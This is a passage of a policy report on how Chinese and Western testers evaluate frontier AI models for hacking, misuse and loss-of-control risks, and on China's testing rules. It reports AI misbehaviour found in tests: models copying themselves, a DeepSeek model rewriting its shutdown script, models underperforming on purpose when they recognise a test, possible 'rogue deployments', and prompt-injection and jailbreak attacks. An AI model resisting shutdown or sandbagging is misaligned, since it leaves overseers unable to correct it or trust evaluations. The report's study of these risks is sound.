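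The Laboratory's most useful result for ordinary companies came from a test that didn't require access to model weights. The team gave agents outside code with malicious content, and the attacks succeeded in 82% to 95% of cases across ten models. When the team added an explicit safety reminder to the prompt, the success rate fell to about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but stayed at 83% for Doubao, 87% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 89% for ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Companies can use this finding directly when choosing a model for their coding agents, and it applies to the version they would buy.

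### A tester that also builds models

Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own open-weight models, called Intern, but neither the 2025 list nor the 2026 list includes one. The Laboratory therefore avoids grading its own work, though it still has a stake in how its rivals' models score, and its own models are not compared with theirs.

The report's published numbers don't suggest a bias towards Chinese developers. American models had the highest, and so most worrying, hacking scores, but they also responded best to the safety reminder. Haste is probably a bigger problem than bias, since the report's text contradicts its own table about whether a firewall held, which another round of checking might have caught.

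### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is meant to track changes over time, which a one-off report can't do. It covers models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Loss of control here means a model acting against what people intend, in ways they can't easily correct.

A model gets two scores in each area. The capability score measures what the model knows and can do, such as exploiting software flaws or troubleshooting a biology experiment. The safety score measures how it behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which is high for a model that is very capable and poorly protected.

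A highly capable model can therefore still have a low index. According to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude families included some of the most capable models but had consistently low indices in all four areas in the first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three misuse areas. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan in biology.

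The highest index that any model had reached went up in every area over the year:

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index over one year |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biology | 38% |
| Hacking | 31% |
| Chemistry | 17% |

These figures track a running maximum, so they can never fall, and one careless developer can raise them even if everyone else improves. They are a fair measure of the worst that a bad actor could find on the market, but they don't reliably describe the typical model.

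The results of the underlying tests are clearer. The top score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. The top score on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges that the Laboratory has also used, rose from 25 to 40. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at troubleshooting biology protocols.

Protection hadn't kept up. Concordia AI tried 31 jailbreak methods, and only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. In biology, the result depended heavily on the questions. On one set of harmful questions, 40% of models refused more than 80% of them, but on another set, only 15% of models did.

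Open-weight and closed models scored about the same on both capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. The most capable models were mostly closed. The safety finding is limited because a safety score applies to a model as its developer published it, and users can retrain an open-weight model. In later work from Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues argue that the capability levels that trigger concern should be set more conservatively for open-weight models, because a closed model's safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk.

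The trends changed in 2026. Concordia AI released its first-quarter report on 29 May. According to the headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 19 July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. By 12 August, it was reporting that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

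"Severalfold" is far larger than the 17% to 50% of the year before. Some of the jump may be real, since hacking ability in particular grew quickly in 2026. But a new version of a platform can bring new tests and scoring methods as well as new models, so it would be a mistake to treat the two sets of figures as one trend.

Concordia AI also works with at least one of the developers in this field, Z.ai, with which it wrote the open-weight framework. It might therefore prefer to stay on good terms with a partner. This problem is milder than the one METR and the government institutes have, because an annoyed company can't block Concordia AI's access to a public model.

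### Fudan University

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, one of the best-known Chinese studies of released models. They ran two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, in an agent system and told each to make a working copy of itself on the same computer. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

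The study comes closer to the ordinary meaning of self-replication than the Laboratory's cluster test does. The models ran locally, so the copies included the weights. However, the researchers had asked for a copy, and nothing prevented the models from making one. Copying files that a model is allowed to read is much easier than stealing them from a guarded server.

In January 2026 a Fudan group and its partners published a safety report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models. They tested behaviour more than dangerous ability, covering written answers, questions about images and image generation. GPT-5.2 had the most even results. Every model did much worse under deliberate attack than on standard safety tests, which fits what Concordia AI had found about jailbreaks a few months earlier. OpenAI and Google hadn't published the weights of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the group could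 test those models only through the companies' own services.

### Is this a difference between countries?

Fudan is a university and UK AISI is part of a government, so comparing them exaggerates the contrast between China and the West. Western academics mostly test public models too. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto used publicly available models to power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm adapted its strategy as it moved from device to device. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this case more concerning than the incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

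Western companies do the same kind of work. The security firm Gray Swan runs its own tests on each new release and publishes every result. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by November 2026, and they closely resemble those on Concordia AI's platform. A single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

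Gray Swan has one methodological advantage, which is that it keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data. CyBench is public, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Any Chinese group could gain the same advantage by writing its own questions and keeping them private.

Chinese and American results can support each other. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score of all frontier models in late 2025 on an index from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Concordia AI had put the Claude family in its low-risk group that autumn. The two indices don't measure quite the same things, but the similar results are reassuring because they come from two outside groups with no shared funder.

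Testers outside government can also get early access. In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. No one could have reached that conclusion from an API account, because it depended partly on what the companies were doing internally.

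| Tester | Kind of organisation | Access described in its published work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government institute | Before and after release, by agreement |
| METR | Nonprofit | Internal models, by agreement |
| Gray Swan | Company | Each new release |
| University of Toronto team | University | Public models |
| Fudan University | University | Public models |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Public models |
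| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research laboratory | Public models |

The universities in the table are in the same position, whichever country they are in. The West also has a handful of public and private organisations that developers have agreed to give access. Chinese universities have had some access at home, since researchers from two of them helped Z.ai test GLM-5.3 early.

The Laboratory is harder to classify, because it has government backing but has published these reports as research. A proper comparison with CAISI and UK AISI would use Chinese state bodies. At least one state-affiliated think tank also tests models. AI Safety in China reported that the think tank found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

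## Is anything tested before release in China?

Yes. A company must assess a chatbot's safety itself and register it with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. This assessment deals mostly with content. Some developers also let outside partners test their strongest models before publishing the weights. But no Chinese body is publicly known to have a standing agreement to test companies' unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, as CAISI and UK AISI do.

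### What a chatbot needs before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the filing system. The main rules for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. They require anyone providing a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment, according to the clause quoted in Jia Kai's (贾开) *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot would have trouble arguing that this requirement doesn't apply to its product.

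Developers test their own models. They have to enter them in a government algorithm registry, which requires a safety self-assessment, according to *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Ng of Concordia AI. Most of the requirements come from a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. It covers the training data, the model and the provider's protective measures, and it sorts the risks into five categories. Ng said regulators had focused until then on social stability and data security, so a company preparing a filing probably spends more time on politically sensitive answers than on hacking.

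The document also suggests that providers watch for more serious long-term risks, such as deception, self-replication and help with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. In 2024 it had no concrete tests for these risks, and the first draft of a national standard based on it didn't specify them at all. A company could therefore complete the process without checking whether its model can break into a network. Ng thought regulators could plausibly add such checks, for example by telling developers to cover biological weapons in the self-assessment. That would be easier than building a new system, though companies would still be assessing their own models.

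The consequences of failure are less clear. Jia, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says the TC260 document isn't binding in itself but gives the authorities a reference for judging a service. Since registration is compulsory, a company that doesn't satisfy the regulator presumably can't launch lawfully until it fixes the problem and files again. If so, the CAC has a legal power to block launches that CAISI and UK AISI lack. However, its testing for dangerous capabilities is limited.

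Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who leads one of the groups drafting a possible AI law, said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on a model to find its flaws. According to the summary of the interview in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

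In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, also said that compliance testing still needed work. Wang said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safeguards (China National Radio's website 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026).

### A model released only as weights

The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) fairly describes the rules for public chatbots, but it doesn't fit the release of model weights.

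The 2023 rule applies to companies that provide a service. Its wording suggests that a developer wouldn't have to file if it only uploaded weights to a download site and didn't run a chatbot or an API for people in China, although a company that later built a public chatbot on the same weights would. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) likewise describes Chinese regulation as unusually well developed for AI services hosted inside the country, especially on censorship and monitoring.

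Large developers usually offer a hosted service and also publish weights. DeepSeek, for example, does both, and the models it hosts on its app and API presumably go through the filing system. But the hosted service has filters that the downloaded weights lack. In November 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A test of the hosted service would have found a rate close to 12%, while someone running the downloaded weights would see a rate closer to 40%.

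Webster argues that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. The government surely does have that power, but his conclusion is weaker, because officials would also have allowed the releases if they had never examined the models' hacking ability.

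Webster has a better explanation for why Beijing might feel able to wait. The usual estimate in Silicon Valley is that the best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, so American companies should run into any new danger first. Chinese officials would then have time to block a release or demand changes. This could work for dangers that come with general capability, such as skill at finding software flaws. It would work much less well for problems peculiar to one model, such as how easily users can remove its safeguards, because someone would have to test that model to find them.

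### Certificates from CAICT

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, runs the closest thing China has to a regular government testing programme for AI models. It launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance, the AIIA, to get companies to take part.

Companies register for a round of tests, CAICT runs the evaluations, and participants receive certificates. For the first round of 2026, CAICT scheduled the evaluations for June and July. The tests covered coding models, platforms for developing models, AI smartphones and agents, among other things.

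This calendar makes the programme a poor check on releases. A company that finishes a model in March would have to wait three months for the tests to start, and the announced procedure does not require it to. Registration is also voluntary, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can choose not to register.

CAICT's results can still be uncomfortable for the industry. In July 2025, CAICT published the results of coding safety tests on 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek.

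| CAICT's rating, July 2025 | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 were therefore at medium or high risk. The coding tests weren't built to measure risks from biological weapons or loss of control, so the ratings are weak evidence about either. The three companies had put many of their models online for anyone to download, so CAICT was probably testing released models rather than previewing new ones.

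Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. For example, it reported that the rate of harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 tripled under attack, without naming the model. Anonymity may persuade more companies to sign up, but it means that customers such as banks can't tell which model to avoid, and that the developer faces much less pressure to fix it.

CAICT made some exceptions. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, it named DeepSeek's R1 and reported that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. It called this a new type of content security risk. American or British testers would probably not treat a sensitive topic in a model's private reasoning as a danger in itself, and the example shows how much Chinese testing is still shaped by concerns about content.

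The programme is broadening, at least on paper. CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark on 10 February 2026, as AI Safety in China reported. The new version adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, and extends to agents and to settings such as energy, finance and transport. These additions bring the benchmark much closer to what UK AISI and CAISI look for.

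CAICT hasn't announced when it will run the full new benchmark. The categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of it. During 2025, CAICT's published results narrowed to hallucinations and coding safety, although it had originally planned to cover more. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

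### Why CnAISDA doesn't negotiate access

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. It hasn't negotiated access to unreleased models because its founders set it up for a different purpose.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition of existing institutions, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all of which run their own evaluations. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua University. Its main function is to represent China in international discussions, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The paper, based on dozens of interviews, found few signs that the association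 was taking on domestic work such as testing models.

Singer and colleagues see political advantages in this arrangement, because the government can take part in international talks without choosing one institution to lead at home or imposing testing requirements that might slow Chinese developers. CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear. A Chinese company asked to give CnAISDA an unreleased model might reasonably wonder who would see the results, whereas a company working with UK AISI knows it is dealing with part of a government department.

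Another, simpler reason may be that many of the best Chinese models come with downloadable weights, so CnAISDA's members can test them thoroughly after release without asking anyone. Waiting does little harm to their research, even if the results come too late to affect the release.

CnAISDA moved slightly closer to testing in July 2025. At a meeting it hosted in Shanghai, CAICT and other members published safety commitments for Chinese companies, which included guarding against frontier risks. According to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang Miao 汪淼, 2025), CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and test verification. That could have led to access to models before release, but the plan didn't mention unreleased models, and CAICT would do the checking rather than CnAISDA.

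This doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. CnAISDA doesn't appear to have announced any agreement on model access, and the new domestic work has been on standards. In March TC260 created a working group to write AI safety standards, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs include one from CAICT and one from the Ministry of Public Security's research institute. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. The group has not announced a programme for testing models before release.

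### Developers that hold back the weights

The clearest examples of testing before an irreversible release come from the developers themselves. In 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot, another Beijing developer, launched strong models and planned to publish their weights later.

| Model | Launched or announced | Weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 17 July 2026 | Planned for 27 July | 10 days |
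| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026 | 28 August | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days |

A gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights doesn't prove that anyone used the time for safety testing. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had used up its computing capacity. A developer might also delay the weights to earn money from its own service before competitors can host the model.

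Z.ai gave safety as its reason, but it didn't apply the same caution to the whole GLM-5.3 family. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while those of GLM-5.3 were still to come. People had already been using Flash under the name Ox Alpha without knowing who made it.

GLM-5.3's licence adds one more check after release. Only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review to offer the model to outsiders as a service, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026) from the technology site IT Home (IT之家). The rule might stop a large cloud company from offering the model carelessly, but it can't do much about a criminal who downloads it.

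Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai were among the Z.ai partners with access to GLM-5.3 during its gap, though neither university runs one of the regular programmes that test public models. It is unclear whether the researchers could publish their findings or advise against releasing the weights. Moonshot doesn't appear to have announced any outside testers, academic or commercial, for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

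Academics didn't necessarily need an invitation to test GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights. The company was already selling access through an API and a coding subscription, so anyone who paid could test the model and warn Z.ai while it could still withhold the weights.

Two weeks is a short time for testing, but a group with its tests ready could run them through the API and report back. Only partners with deeper access could have checked in time whether the safeguards would survive retraining.

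DeepSeek has gone further in writing its rules down. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, so a model approved for online use doesn't automatically qualify for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes the policy as restricting the release of weights.

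DeepSeek will decide whether to release a model's weights by comparing the model with the strongest one that people can already download and with the leading closed models. The reasoning is presumably that a new model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available to download. This is sensible for a single release, but if every developer reasons the same way, each release raises the baseline for the next. A series of small increases in danger could then put a very dangerous model online without anyone having approved a large increase.

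DeepSeek also appears to give the approvals itself. The policy is only days old, and nobody outside the company has seen it stop a release.

### How many developers publish their results

These cases are exceptions in the public record. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the firm's findings in October, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relayed them.

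| What the company had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model, at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety result for that specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The first two rows overlap because the nine are among the 31. The remaining 13 releases had some kind of safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a particular model.

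The count includes only published tests, and companies may have run many more privately. Any company that launched a chatbot in China after August 2023 should have completed a self-assessment, but it did not have to publish the results. Some of the 813 releases without a disclosure must therefore have been tested, unless companies ignored the filing rules on a huge scale.

The denominator of 857 models from nine companies is also broad. It must include many minor versions and small models, and it goes back to 2021, before there was much to test for. Counting only each company's strongest model in 2026 would be more useful. The share with published results might well be higher by that count, though it would need to be much higher to be reassuring. SemiAnalysis covered only Chinese companies, so its figures can't be used to compare them with American ones.

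Nine releases with results by launch is still very few. Outsiders can question a pre-release test only if they know it happened and how it went. Private tests may have led companies to fix problems, but customers and other researchers cannot check whether they did.

### The rules in preparation

The Chinese government is working on several rules and standards that could change this. The most prominent is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260 published on 14 September 2026 with guidance from the CAC.

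TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises both open-source and closed models. It warns that users can remove or weaken an open-source model's safeguards, and that the developer can't repair every copy. It says the developer of a closed model sets the safety rules alone, and that outsiders have trouble checking them. It also describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, or that performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test. The last problem affects any system that relies on evaluations, because a self-assessment is unreliable if the model behaves differently during it.

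This is a clear advance on version 2.0, from September 2025, which warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted with some disappointment that that version's only proposed remedy was that assessment of the flaws such models pass on "should be strengthened".

But version 3.0 is guidance too. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick that regulators can judge a company by, in an interview published by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that ignored it might face questions from the CAC even if it hadn't broken a law. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese research institute that helped draft it, described an evaluation system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The outside checks could become testing before release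 if regulators chose to schedule them then. So far, Chinese standards allow but don't require developers to commission a third-party assessment, and China hasn't proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The industry ministry is preparing its own benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that one of the ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to help build it. Companies will therefore help write the tests for their own models. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Hacking ability and biological weapons aren't among these six measures. The TC260 document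 used for filings also has five categories, so the benchmark may mostly standardise the tests that companies already do.

A national AI law could go further by making testing compulsory. The foreign ministry's senior official for AI said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, but the government hasn't published a bill. So far there are only drafts and proposals by scholars.

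| Rule or proposal | Status | Would it require outside testing before release? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published guidance | No, though regulators could use it to ask for tests |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | In development | No, it supplies tests but no duty to take them |
| Model law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Expert draft | Not in its published outline, which asks developers to assess their own risks |
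| Proposals from the China University of Political Science and Law | Expert draft and articles | Not clearly, though they call for safety oversight through a model's whole life |
| Risk assessment centre for open-source AI | Academic proposal | Possibly, depending on its powers |

The last proposal comes from Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe at Tongji University. They don't think open-source AI urgently needs regulation yet, but they argue that a jump in capability could quickly change that, and that China lacks adequate ways to assess such models or track their spread. They propose a permanent centre that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and sort models by capability and how widely they could spread. The top tier would be for models that pose a serious threat if malicious people get hold of them. To be of much use for that tier, the centre would need access to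 a model before anyone could download it and the power to delay its release.

The expert drafts of a national law may have the opposite effect. Both drafts that Ng described in 2024 set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size but included exemptions for open-source AI. Later versions put more weight on extreme risks. If a final law kept a broad exemption, closed models could face stricter testing than open-weight models, even though a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall weights after releasing them.

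## What access do testers have to the other side's models?

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is publicly known to have an agreement with a Chinese developer. When they test a Chinese model, they are in much the same position as Fudan University or Concordia AI testing an American one. They wait for the release and use what is publicly available. It is useful to compare these tests with the institutes' tests of models from developers they do have agreements with, because the testers and many of the tests are the same but the access differs.

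### CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi

The US government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported on three open-weight DeepSeek models released that year, R1 (January), R1-0528 (May) and V3.1 (August). It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, but didn't specify in its announcement whether it had downloaded the weights or used an API.

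The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the three. DeepSeek's models also did badly on security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, so readers have some reason to be wary of its comparisons. But CAISI has also published results that don't support that message. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

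Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December, again without specifying how it had run the model. CAISI described Kimi as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That fits the CyBench results, where both models scored 40%, but not the results on CVE-Bench, a second hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. GPT-5 was well ahead of both.

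CAISI also tested Kimi for censorship. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English. CAICT, the Chinese government's research academy, had the opposite concern about DeepSeek's R1 and had counted politically sensitive reasoning as a risk.

### How CAISI measures a lag in months

DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in late April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and published its evaluation on 1 May. It concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

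The estimate uses item response theory, a method from exam marking. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

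CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of success. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI calculates the lag by finding an American model of similar ability, here GPT-5, and counting back to its release.

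A single ability score hides a lot. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one mathematics test, 97% to 92%, but scored only 32% on a hacking test where Opus scored 46%. (CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks.)

DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look weak. On GPQA Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 78%. The gap may be smaller on GPQA partly because V4 Pro saw similar material in training, but both models also scored close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap.

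### Two tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is unusually clear about access. The team downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to customers, and it checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Avoiding the API also keeps private test questions off a Chinese company's servers, though CAISI didn't give that as a reason.

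GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. In hacking, it was closer to Opus 4.6, released four months before it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, scored 57.2%.

The three American models ran without their system-level safeguards, the filters that developers put around a model, but kept their refusal training. The public versions have the filters on, so an ordinary customer couldn't have run the same comparison. A Chinese group that tried it through public APIs would probably get lower hacking scores for the American models, which would make the American lead look smaller than it is. CAISI's estimate of how far China trails therefore depends partly on its access to American models.

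With GLM-5.2's weights, CAISI could have trained away the model's refusals, but it tested only prompts, and it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose, which is a more realistic way for an attacker to ask.

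UK AISI published its own results in mid-July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber ranges and on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. UK AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs.

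GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the range, which puts it four to seven months behind. In UK AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

UK AISI puts both models four to seven months behind, but this understates V4 Pro's lag. V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the cyber range it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and hadn't been among the best hacking models when it came out.

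UK AISI didn't use the developers' own services. It may have run the weights itself or used another company that hosts them. It also made no special effort to elicit the models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Safeguards hardly affected the testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

### Kimi K3, before the weights came out

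Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They didn't explain how they had accessed the model, but they most likely used a hosted version because the weights weren't public yet. They reported that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of tests.

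*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The benchmark's highest level is arbitrary code execution, or running any code the attacker likes on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

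The institutes didn't name the American models in that comparison, so outsiders can't repeat it. Small differences in these scores also mean little, since the joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench and CAISI had published 21.4% for the same model six days earlier.

Two foreign governments with no known agreement with Moonshot published a warning four days before the company planned to release its model's weights. They could do so only because Moonshot released the model in steps. Their assessment was shallower than it would have been with the weights, but Moonshot could still have withheld the weights after reading it.

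UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 again once the weights were out. By late November, the list of posts on its website included no such result and no test of any newer Chinese model. CAISI doesn't appear to have published one either. The weights of both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were available by then, so the lack of published results isn't explained by a lack of access.

| Tester | Model | Released | Results published | How the tester ran it | Estimated gap |
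|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | January, May and August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Not stated | None in months |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Not stated | None in months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Weights on its own servers | About 8 months overall |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Weights on its own servers | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
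| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | Not through Z.ai | 4 to 7 months in hacking |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Probably a hosted version | None in months |

The gap may have narrowed further since July. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the private security firm Irregular found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any part of Irregular's hardest test suite. The best closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days on a general index, which doesn't measure hacking in particular.

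The gap is smaller for an attacker than any of these estimates, because attackers would have to get past the filters on the best American models, while anyone with enough hardware can run GLM-5.2 without filters.

### What Chinese groups can reach

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. Google's list of regions where its Gemini API is available doesn't include mainland China.

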